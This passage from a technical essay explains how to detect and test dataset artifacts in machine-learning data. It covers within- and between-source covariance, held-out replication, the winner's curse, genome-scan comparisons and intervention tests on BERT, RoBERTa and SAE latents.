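The first term on the right is the average covariance within sources. The second measures whether sources with more of the feature also have more of the label. The table applies the formula to three of the invented examples: the two sources from the discussion of confounding, in which the feature and the label each occurred in 80% of one source and 20% of the other; the characters and the stock phrase; and the warning notices.

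| Example | Pooled | Within sources | Between sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources with unrelated properties | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Character in the prompt and stock phrase | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Warning notice and toxic label | 0.150 | 0.006 | 0.144 |

A report should include odds ratios as well. In the last example, the notice has an odds ratio of 16 on each website, but only 4% of the covariance is within websites. The within-source and between-source parts of the covariance can also have opposite signs and cancel. A pooled screen would then miss the feature, even though it is associated with the label both within and between sources.

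The between-source figure may not generalize when there are few sources. Two hospitals provide only two data points, so they cannot show that hospitals with more pneumonia generally use a certain marker. But the association still matters to someone training a model on those two hospitals, because it is in the training data whether or not it holds elsewhere.

The intended use of the data determines which association counts as the artifact. A hospital that wants to rank its own patients by risk of pneumonia needs signs that vary within the hospital, so the between-hospital association is an artifact. A health agency that wants to estimate the number of cases across the same hospitals could reasonably use the hospital as evidence, because the rates really do differ between hospitals, provided they remain stable. Similarly, a difference in the mix of websites is a nuisance for a linguist studying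 how people express criticism, but it may be the most important finding for a developer training a chatbot on the same texts.

Developers sometimes even want responses to end with "I hope it is correct." *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) evaluates models on mathematics problems with a prompt that asks for exactly this ending. For a developer who plans to use that prompt, the phrase is correct formatting when the prompt requests it, but a link between the phrase and coding problems that mention a character would still be an artifact.

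## What replication on held-out data can show

Held-out replication tests a finding again on data that played no part in producing it. Success can rule out some explanations for the finding, but not those that also affect the held-out data. For example, an association caused by differences between two hospitals will replicate in other X-rays from the same hospitals.

### Four ways to hold out data

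If a dataset is split at random into two parts, a feature that passed the screen in the first part only by luck will usually fail in the second. But both parts contain the same sources, annotators and filters, so anything systematic will replicate. In the two-source example, where the feature and the label were unrelated within each source, the combined chi-squared was 259. Each random half would have about half as many documents of each type, so its chi-squared would be about 130, a z of about 11. The feature would pass a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words in both halves.

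Geneticists have the same problem when they split a large biobank. Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, pointed out that the two parts are arguably not independent, because the same project collected, processed and checked all the data. Ravuru and Srivastava split MultiNLI examples at random. Replication on such a split can rule out chance as the explanation for a result, but not, for instance, a difference between the genres in MultiNLI.

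A grouped split keeps related examples together, such as those from one document, prompt or annotator. It can expose findings that depend on a few clusters. For example, the 408 uses of "Matilda" in fiction by men all came from one text. A random split of the sentences would put about 204 uses in each half, and the name would seem typical of male authors in both. A split that kept texts whole would put all 408 uses in one half and none in the other. In 2019, Mor Geva and colleagues found that models trained on crowdsourced language data often did worse on examples from annotators who had not contributed to the training set, a drop that a random split would have hidden.

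Testing on a held-out source can expose source confounding. A researcher might screen nine websites together and test the findings on a tenth. Differences between websites cannot create an association within the tenth, although differences between its own sections or authors still can. The test is impossible if all of the tenth website's examples have the same label.

Newly collected data can expose faults in one round of collection, such as a temporary filter. They can also expose findings that arose because researchers tested too many ideas on the same held-out set. Model responses are cheap to collect, and DISCO collects new ones for every test. New human-written data cost much more, and they will contain the old artifacts if the writers' instructions encourage the same habits. MultiNLI used text from more genres than SNLI but gave writers similar instructions, and negation still predicted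 contradiction.

Changing the instructions is more informative than repeating the standard procedure because it tests whether the procedure contributes to the artifacts. In 2020, Samuel Bowman and colleagues collected five inference datasets of about 8,500 examples each, one with a standard procedure and four with alternatives. All four alternatives reduced known artifacts, especially those in which workers edited existing text instead of starting with an empty box. This is evidence that the standard procedure contributed to the artifacts.

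| Held-out data | What they can expose | What they tend to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Chance findings and inflated estimates | Effects of clusters, sources and annotators' habits |
| Grouped split | Findings that depend on a few documents, prompts or annotators | Source confounding and widespread habits |
| Held-out source | Associations due to differences between sources | Habits common to all the sources |
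| New data, same instructions | Faults in one round of collection | Habits that the instructions encourage |

### The winner's curse

Findings that pass a strict threshold often do so partly by luck, so their estimated strength tends to be too high. Geneticists call this the winner's curse. Suppose a feature's true association is 3 standard errors above zero, and a screen reports features with a z of at least 5. The observed z varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so it reaches 5 only about 2% of the time. When it does, the estimate is at least two thirds too high. If the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.1, the true odds ratio is 1.35, but any odds ratio the screen reports for this feature will be at least 1.65.

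| True association, in standard errors | Chance of reaching a z of 5 | Average z when it does | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 5.3 | 164% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 79% |
| 5 | 50% | 5.8 | 16% |
| 7 | 98% | 7.1 | 1% |

The winner's curse barely affects very strong artifacts, such as "nobody" in SNLI. It matters most for features that just pass the threshold, and a large vocabulary may contain many of these. If 1,000 words had a true association of 3 standard errors, about 23 would pass, all with exaggerated estimates. A list of the 20 strongest features has the same problem even without a threshold. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* calls this ranking bias.

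Any of the four kinds of held-out data can provide a fresh estimate, because luck in the first sample does not carry over. *The projack* gives an example from a scan for genetic variants linked to psoriasis. The first sample had 1,350 patients and 1,400 other people, and the second had 5,000 of each. For all ten leading variants listed, the odds ratio was closer to 1 in the second sample.

The winner's curse also makes replication seem more likely than it is. An analyst who believed the average estimate of 5.4 in the second row of the table would expect the feature to reach a z of 3 in an equally large second sample 99% of the time, but the real chance is 50%.

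Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured this effect in 1,652 associations that 100 papers on traits such as height had tried to replicate. The original estimates implied that about 91% should have a p-value below 0.05 in the second sample, but only 48% did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 54%. Much of the remaining gap seemed to come from papers that overstated how many people they had tested for each variant, or that used a second sample with different ancestry. In the 39 papers without these problems, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. Many of the failures were therefore what one would expect from associations that are real but weaker than first estimated.

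### Splitting the data or testing them together

Early genome scans often had two stages because reading DNA was expensive. Researchers tested every variant in some participants, then tested only the promising variants in the rest. They usually treated the second stage as a replication that had to be significant on its own. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) compared this with combining the data from both stages and applying a stricter threshold. The combined analysis almost always detected more real associations. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009), in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, added that testing every variant in every participant would be better still if cost did not matter.

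Counting words costs almost nothing, so screening a fixed vocabulary in two stages saves little money. Suppose 200 of 28,000 words have a real association, each with an expected z of 5 in the full data, and the tests are independent. In half of the data, the expected z is 3.5. The table compares the expected results of three analyses.

| Analysis | Real associations found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
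| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% on all the data | 185 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% on one half, then again on the other half | 75 | Fewer than 1 |
| p-value below 0.01 in one half, then Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% on the other half | 145 | 5 |

Requiring two strict tests removes nearly all the false findings, but also 110 of the 185 real ones. Making the first test lenient recovers many of these, but still yields 40 fewer real findings than a single analysis of all the data.

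Huffman described a similar loss in a study of how people's heart rates respond to exercise. The researchers used about 40,000 UK Biobank participants for discovery and 27,000 for replication, and also analysed the two groups together. Only half of the genetic regions that were significant in the combined data were significant in the discovery group. Many were not promising enough to enter the replication stage.

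In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), the NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies warned against splitting one well-powered study into two less conclusive ones, and preferred independent datasets for replication.

Splitting is more useful when a language model has read the data and written the hypotheses, because a test on the second half needs to correct only for those hypotheses. Splitting can also save money if people or language models must judge whether each text has a feature.

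A replication should test the same claim as the original analysis. The working group wanted an effect on the same trait, in the same direction and of similar size, for the same genetic variant or one almost always inherited with it. Kraft and colleagues warned that researchers could otherwise "move the goalposts" by finding some other significant variant nearby. In a text screen, the equivalent would be replacing "nobody" with "never", or a length threshold of ten words with one of twelve, after seeing the held-out data. Analysts should fix the feature, the program or prompt that detects it, the label and the direction beforehand.

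### When failure to replicate points to an artifact

Bush and Moore recommend that geneticists replicate a finding in the same population before trying others. If a large enough second study doesn't find the association, the original finding was probably false. Failure to replicate in a different population is weaker evidence against it. Some variants near the diabetes gene TCF7L2, for instance, have different associations with the disease in West Africa and East Asia than in Europe. These differences helped geneticists narrow down which part of the region mattered. Still, an association found in many populations is generally more credible than one found in only one.

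In a search for artifacts, failure to replicate on data from other sources often strengthens the case that an association is an artifact. If "pizza" predicts praise on one restaurant website but not on others, the association probably reflects that website's users or restaurants. Unless it also replicates in new reviews from the original website, however, it could be a chance finding.

An association that appears in every dataset is harder to interpret. It may be a legitimate part of the task, as with "amazing" and praise, or it may result from similar instructions to crowdworkers, as with much of the association between negation and contradiction. Replication cannot distinguish these explanations if the crowdworkers had the same habit in all the datasets.

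Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, calculated how much bias weakens the evidence from replication. They assumed that each study had a 90% chance of detecting a real association and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the association is real by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If bias independently turns 10% of each study's negative results into positive ones, the multiplier falls to 0.91/0.145, or about 6. If the same bias guaranteed success in every study, further replications would provide no evidence.

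### Testing whether two sources differ

A significant result in one source and an insignificant result in another do not show that the sources differ. Suppose a feature has an odds ratio of 2 on website A, with a standard error of 0.1 for its logarithm. On website B, it occurs in only 20 reviews, 11 positive and 9 negative, and the many other reviews are evenly divided. Its odds ratio there is 1.22, far from significant. The appropriate test compares the two directly:

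z = (ln OR_A − ln OR_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

The standard error for website B is about 0.45, so z is (0.69 − 0.20)/0.46, or about 1.1. The data are therefore compatible with the same association on both websites. If the feature occurred in 2,000 reviews on website B in the same proportions, z would be about 4.5 and the difference would be clear.

The estimate for website A should come from held-out reviews. Otherwise, the winner's curse can make an ordinary association look like an artifact of one source. For example, a feature with a true odds ratio of 1.35 on every website might pass the screen on website A because chance raised its estimate there to 1.65, then have an estimate of about 1.35 on website B.

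With many sources, requiring a significant result in every one is too strict. If each of ten tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real association, all ten will detect it only 11% of the time. It is better to estimate the average association and how much it varies. Kraft and colleagues give a formula for the range in which the association in a new source is likely to fall:

μ ± t√(τ² + SE²).

Here μ is the average log odds ratio, SE is its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true log odds ratios across sources. For a 95% range, t comes from a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sources minus two.

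Consider a feature with an average odds ratio of 2 across six websites, an SE of 0.2 and a τ of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 1.4 to 3.0, so the average association is clearly positive. But with a t of 2.78, the range for a seventh website is about 0.6 to 6.9, so the feature could be a strong sign of praise there or a slight sign of criticism. More reviews from the same six websites would narrow this range only a little.

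### Searching for differences between datasets

A search can also use differences between datasets to find artifacts in the first place. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this with classifiers that labelled reviews as positive or negative. Their method had three steps:

1. They ran the same classifier on two datasets and scored each word by how much attention the classifier paid to it when making a prediction. They lowered the scores of rare words.
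2. They put the scores from each dataset on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted one dataset's scores from the other's. A word like "Spielberg" might be important in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, whereas "great" should be important in both.
3. They replaced each remaining word with close synonyms. If this had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, they removed the word from the list of suspected artifacts.

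The third step was necessary because differences between datasets can also come from subject matter. "Delicious" legitimately signals praise in restaurant reviews but rarely appears in film reviews, so it looks much like an artifact in the second step.

Crowdworkers then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. Wang and colleagues counted a word as a true artifact if the crowdworkers judged that it did not. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 words that were true artifacts by this standard after each step.

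| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For the film reviews, comparing datasets only raised the number of artifacts from one to two, while replacing synonyms raised it to 16. The perfect score for kitchen products is less impressive than it looks. The list included "utensils" and brand names such as "Pyrex", which do not express sentiment. However, buyers may really be happier with some brands than others, and that association could help predict ratings.

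The ranking also had no estimated error rate. Selecting the largest differences favours words whose scores happened to be too high in one dataset or too low in the other. Wang and colleagues could have checked for this by ranking the words on half of each dataset and measuring the differences again on the other half.

Ravuru and Srivastava raised a more basic objection. The method works only if at least one of the datasets lacks the artifact, and they argued that this is rarely true when the datasets share an annotation procedure. They did not test this, but SNLI and MultiNLI support their argument. Negation predicts contradiction in both, so subtracting one dataset's scores from the other's would remove much of the evidence for the best-known artifact in either. The objection applies less to the comparison of SST-2 with Yelp, because crowdworkers labelled the film excerpts whereas Yelp's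 reviewers gave their own star ratings. It applies more to Wang and colleagues' comparison of kitchen products with electronics, because both sets of reviews come from Amazon and any habit common to its reviewers would tend to cancel out.

The best comparison dataset has the same task and similar subject matter but a different collection procedure. For negation, this could be a set of sentence pairs that people found in existing text and then labelled, because nobody wrote those sentences to fit a label.

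The table below combines replication in the original source with a test in other sources. "No" means that there were enough data to detect an association of the expected size, but none appeared.

| Replicates in the original source? | Present in other sources? | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An artifact of the source, or a legitimate sign specific to its subject | Read examples and compare with another source on the same subject |
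| Yes | Yes | A legitimate part of the task, or a shared collection habit | Test data from a different collection procedure |
| No | No | A chance finding or the effect of a few clusters | Drop it |
| No | Yes | A lucky first result that happened to match a real association elsewhere, or a change within the original source | Check for changes over time and treat the association elsewhere as a new finding |

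The choice of other sources can change the answer. If a researcher found that negation was associated with contradiction in SNLI and then checked MultiNLI, negation would go in the second row, with "amazing" in film reviews. If they instead checked sentence pairs from existing text and found no such association, negation would go in the first row. "Amazing" would probably stay in the second row however people collected the reviews.

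## From association in the data to reliance by a model

Held-out data can confirm that an association is a stable property of a dataset, but a model trained on the dataset may still not use it. Testing whether the model relies on the feature requires changing the input, the model's internal state or the training data and checking whether the output changes.

### Why observed associations are not enough

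Suppose that every positive review in a dataset contains both a star emoji and the phrase "verified buyer", and no negative review contains either. Let x₁ be 1 if the emoji is present and 0 if it is not, and let x₂ do the same for the phrase. A model could score each review as

score = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂.

For any value of w, the score is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. The emoji is perfectly associated with both the labels and the model's scores, and more reviews of the same kind would not help determine w. But deleting only the emoji from a positive review lowers the score by w, which is 1 if the model uses only the emoji and 0 if it uses only the phrase.

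Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved a general version of this for SAE latents. If an intervention moves a model's internal state in a direction in which the observed states never vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. Correlations, rank tests, regression coefficients and any other score calculated from observed activations and outputs therefore cannot determine the effect. Someone who has the model's weights can avoid the problem by calculating gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the internal state.

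### Post hoc explanations

Researchers used to hope that explanations of individual predictions would reveal reliance on artifacts. One common type, feature attribution, highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested several such methods in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting artifacts in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

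They first had to confirm that a model had learned the artifact. They took images that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the artifact, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class, which they called the spurious score. They counted a model as relying on the artifact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all the artifacts and classes.

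When the artifact was known, some methods could confirm that a model relied on the tag or the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Someone who does not know about an artifact may look only at explanations for images without it, and no method conclusively revealed the problem from those explanations. Feature attribution also raised false alarms by highlighting artifacts that a normal model did not use.

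Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible artifacts, participants could not detect the faulty models with any type of explanation. With a warning, only one method helped, and only for visible artifacts. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies.

An artifact screen can supply the list of suspected artifacts that the participants lacked. The spurious score could then test each one directly, without requiring an explanation.

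### From 625 candidates to ten features

UNMASK, the automated screen of Ravuru and Srivastava, combines a list of suspects with interventions. For MultiNLI, it worked as follows:

1. The program gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, GPT-4o proposed up to five superficial patterns and wrote a predicate for each, which is a short Python expression that is true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates.
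2. Removing candidates with nearly identical descriptions left 395.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each predicate matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After this step, 301 remained.
4. The program merged candidates that had similar wording and were true for many of the same examples, which left 172.
5. It tested each candidate against each of the three labels on 70% of the examples, using Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. Significant associations with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 went on to a second test on the other 30%.
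6. It ranked the surviving features by a combination of odds ratio, precision and how many of the label's examples they covered. It then kept the top ten, after removing features that mostly occurred together.

The 625 candidates are exactly as many as GPT-4o would produce if it proposed the maximum of five for each of the 125 batches, so the total is weak evidence of how many artifacts MultiNLI contains.

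Withholding the labels was a good choice because it makes the 172 predicates a fixed list, like the latents of an autoencoder trained without labels. The correction therefore only has to cover 172 × 3 = 516 tests. However, GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of the negation artifact in MultiNLI, so its rediscovery of that artifact is weak evidence that it could find unknown ones.

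The split between the two tests kept label proportions equal but ignored premises, genres and annotators. In MultiNLI, few of the 5,000 pairs shared a premise, because they were drawn from about 392,000. Genre is an unlikely confounder, because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, which makes the labels about equally common in every genre. But the habits of a few prolific annotators could still produce associations that replicate across the two tests.

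### Testing reliance with edited examples

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the ten features on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019 that they had trained on MultiNLI. They first checked whether the models made the mistakes that reliance on each feature would produce. For example, a model that relies on negation should often predict contradiction for pairs that contain negation but have a different label. All ten features passed this check on both models. But the check is observational, so another property of the pairs could have caused the mistakes.

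For the intervention, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the feature while preserving the correct label. The program ran the predicate again to confirm that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label of the new pair without seeing the original one. Each accepted edit gave a change in the model's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

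A model counted as relying on the feature if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The table shows the number of distinct examples used in each test and the average change for BERT. The last column was the same for all three training runs of each model.

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Examples | Change in points | Models that relied on it |
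|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
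| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
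| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT therefore relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. BERT's nine features are not all separate shortcuts, since three measure word overlap, five involve negation or other absolute words, and one measures length.

### What else the edits changed

When an example had several of the ten features, GPT-4o tried to remove them all at once. In one example, the hypothesis used "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples in Nepal could be pagodas, and a single rewrite removed four of the features. If the probability of contradiction fell, we could not tell which of the four was responsible. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, Δp is at best an upper limit on each feature's contribution.

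The same example shows that an edit can also remove too little. In the new hypothesis, temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style is "unknown". The predicate for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed. A model that treats "cannot" like "can't" would barely change its prediction, and the test would underestimate the model's reliance on negation.

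Some edits may also have changed the correct label. A person checked 50 accepted edits of MultiNLI pairs and judged that 45 preserved the label on a strict reading. The other five were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If 10% of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model's average probability of contradiction would fall by 10 points without the model relying on any artifact. The changes in the table range from 6.7 to 15 points.

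BERT and RoBERTa had also trained on the original sentences, and a model may be more confident about sentences from its training data than about any rewritten version. To measure this effect, GPT-4o could make control edits that change about as many words in the same examples but leave the suspected feature in place. Only the additional drop in confidence from removing the feature would then count as evidence that the model relies on it.

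RoBERTa's results on the same edited examples provide a partial control. Its probabilities changed by less than 3 points for the three features that only BERT relied on. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so it should have responded at least as strongly to a real change of meaning. Altered labels are therefore unlikely to explain BERT's results for these three features, but the comparison can't rule them out for the other six.

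### The feature with the highest odds ratio

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last feature in the table as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance, but the test had just 27 examples because the feature occurred in only about 1% of contradictions. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the features that passed. The p-value was 0.113 in the training run they report in detail.

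The t-statistic in that run was −1.64. If the change in that run was close to the average of 7.4 points, the standard error was about 4.5 points (7.4/1.64), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 2. The feature with a change of 6.7 points had 75 examples and a standard error of about 2. The two changes differ by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 4.9, so there is no evidence that BERT relied on one feature more than the other.

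The paper estimates that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, but that figure matches a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.01 level the study used, the chance was only about 15%, and raising it to 80% would have required about 120 examples. That many should not be hard to find, because if 1% of the contradictions in the full MultiNLI training set have the feature, the set contains about 1,300 such examples.

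The RoBERTa results are better evidence for the general claim. The combination of a word like "was" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 5.39. But with 78 examples, RoBERTa's t-statistic was −0.11, and its average change was below the 3-point minimum.

### Sentiment words and preference data

UNMASK also selected ten features for each of the film-review datasets IMDb and SST-2, mostly sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Thirteen of the 20 occurred in enough examples for a test on BERT, and none passed. The average probability fell by 0.7 points on IMDb and 0.3 on SST-2.

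Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a success because sentiment words are legitimate evidence, not artifacts. However, a test of reliance cannot distinguish the two, because a classifier that uses "terrible" to recognise negative reviews relies on the word whether or not it is legitimate evidence. The same pipeline found that models trained to detect toxic comments relied on words like "idiot" and "stupid", which are also legitimate evidence.

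More likely, the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they left other evidence of it in the review. The result shows that BERT did not need those particular words, but it may still have used them. Adding "terrible" to a neutral review, for example, might have had a large effect. Substantial changes can also look small when probabilities are near 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.993 is only 0.6 percentage points, but it reduces the odds from 999 to about 142. Measuring the change in log odds would avoid this problem.

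RewardBench2 is a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. It contains chosen and rejected responses for each prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the screen on this dataset, so they learned about the data but not about any model. They report an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in the safety subset, but their detailed list gives this figure for a narrower feature, a refusal phrase in response to a prompt about personal information. Apologetic language in general had an odds ratio of 25.5.

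The proportion of responses with the narrower feature that were chosen rounds to 1.00. If there were no exceptions, the ordinary odds ratio would be infinite, and the value of 161 would depend on an adjustment for the empty cell. The association may also be legitimate, since a safe chatbot should often refuse to disclose personal information.

In another subset, the names of the Harry Potter school houses were associated with chosen responses. The association could easily come from one or two questions to which those names were correct answers. Splitting the examples by prompt instead of by label would have shown whether it did.

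In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates was significant. This could mean that the subset has no superficial artifacts, or that GPT-4o did not propose the right predicates.

### Ablating SAE latents

If a screen uses SAE latents, an experimenter can intervene on them, for example by ablation, which removes a latent's contribution from the model's internal state while the model processes a text. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Wu (2026) tested whether latents with a strong association also had the corresponding effect. The experiment used autoencoders for two layers in each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

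Wu called a latent enriched for a token if that token came next more than four times as often as usual when the latent was active. The experiment took the 150 most enriched latents from each of the four layers. Ablating a latent counted as support for the association if it damaged the model's predictions of the associated token more than its predictions elsewhere, with a standardised difference above 1.96. The experiment compared each latent with three controls that had similar activity but a different associated token.

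Ablation supported 45% of the 405 latents that had enough data and a suitable control, but only 0.5% of the controls when at least two of a latent's three controls had to pass. With a single control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what chance would produce at this threshold. Strong enrichment was therefore informative about a latent's effect, but more than half of the enriched latents failed the test.

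Some of these failures may be due to the test itself. To measure its sensitivity, Wu ablated directions that should affect the token according to the model's gradients. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the enriched latents passed. In Pythia-410M, removing such a direction often had the opposite of the intended effect, so this check could not validate the test. In a second test, which switched each latent on where it was normally inactive, 65% of the 405 latents passed. 30% failed both tests.

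The choice of data also affected the results. Of the original 600 latents, 191 had too few occurrences of their token in the texts reserved for ablation. For 118 of them, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in the texts used for selection, always in the same article. The ablation texts came from different articles and did not contain the name. If all 191 counted as failures, the success rate would fall from 45% to 31%. Wu also changed several parts of the method after seeing the results of a first run, in which 46% of latents and 7% of controls passed.

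Guo and colleagues found that association poorly predicts the effect of an ablation in four language models, on tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In an example they chose afterwards to illustrate this, ablating the latent with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

Across the four models, a gradient calculation correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91% to 97% of the cases where it had any effect. A regression on the latent's activity was right in 17% to 35%. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no effect for latents active only on earlier tokens, and this counted as an error. Gradients were less reliable for large changes because they describe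 the response to a small change.

### Rebalancing thousands of words

A developer can also change the training data and see whether the model changes. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to remove the associations between labels and thousands of words at once (3,866 words for SNLI). They weighted the training examples to make the labels as balanced as possible among the examples containing any given word.

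The retrained models were tested on examples containing the words most strongly associated with each label. The usual label for "nobody", for example, is contradiction. If a model has not learned the association, its errors should be spread evenly between examples with the usual label and examples with another one. The test calculated the probability of getting at least the observed accuracy on the usual labels by chance. It pooled about 50 words per label, so each model needed only one test.

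The next table shows results for SNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates). Imbalance is the average gap between a label's share among examples with a given word or word pair and the share it should have. Each p-value is the largest from three training runs of RoBERTa-large.

| Dataset | Word imbalance, before and after | Word-pair imbalance, before and after | p-value before | p-value after |
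|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| QQP | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Rebalancing made individual words less informative but pairs of neighbouring words more informative, which is the problem Schwartz and Stanovsky had described with their toy dataset. On MultiNLI, where the imbalance was already small, rebalancing increased even the imbalance of single words, from 0.022 to 0.084.

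Strong evidence of bias remained for SNLI and QQP after retraining. Small networks trained only on the reweighted data were also biased, so the bias did not come only from RoBERTa's pretraining. Serrano and colleagues suggested that models learned the old associations through word pairs, or that the examples with unusual labels were too few and too similar. In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 pairs with other labels. To balance this word alone, each of those 13 pairs would need about 364 times the weight of each contradiction, and a model could simply memorise them.

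Even a model that ignores the words will do worse on examples with unusual labels if those examples are harder or more often mislabelled. The test cannot distinguish this from reliance on the words. Its p-values also do not measure the size of the bias, so the change from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ does not show how much of it rebalancing removed.

Ravuru and Srivastava had more success with fewer features. They retrained BERT with a method that discourages it from using the features that had passed the edit test. Its accuracy on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is often misleading, rose from 52% to 65%, which supports the finding that BERT relied on overlap. For toxic comments, they also tried leaving out the one feature that had failed a stricter test, in which each edit removed a single feature. Accuracy for the worst-performing group was 71.8% without that feature and 70.7% with it. This difference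 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Comparing the three interventions

| Intervention | What a clear effect shows | What remains uncertain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing inputs | The model's output depends on something the edit changed | Which change mattered, and whether the correct label stayed the same | Writing and checking the edits |
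| Ablating latents | The output depends on the latent's contribution | Whether the latent matches its description, and what caused the model to use it | Access to the model's weights and a suitable autoencoder |
| Retraining on altered data | Something in the altered data affects what the model learns | Which of the altered associations mattered | At least one training run for each version of the data |

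Editing is usually the cheapest of the three and works on models whose weights are private. Ravuru and Srivastava spent about $7 writing and checking the edits for the ten MultiNLI features, and they reused the edits for both models. Ablation needs no new texts. Gradients can estimate the effects of many latents at once, so an analyst can use them to decide which ablations to run.

Only retraining tests whether an association in the data causes a model's behaviour. The test is most convincing when the change to the data is narrow, as in the Tulu 3 experiment, where the retrained model never used a stock phrase that had been deleted from its training data. Reweighting thousands of words alters so many other associations that a negative result is hard to interpret.

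A negative result from an edit or an ablation applies only to the model tested. In the example with the emoji and the phrase, a model with w = 0 would show no reliance on the emoji in any test. But if a developer then removed "verified buyer" from the data and trained a new model, only the emoji would remain of the two features. BERT and RoBERTa differed on three features after training on the same dataset, so a dataset's publisher should not dismiss an artifact because one model did not rely on it.

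## Where the comparison with genome scans fails

Artifact screens borrow strict thresholds, corrections for ancestry and replication in second samples from genome scans. But genome scans also benefit from facts about DNA that have no equivalent in datasets. Chance decides which of a parent's variants a child receives, DNA comes before the trait, and nobody alters it to mislead researchers. Datasets also differ from samples of research participants in that developers train models on them.

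### Siblings and paired responses

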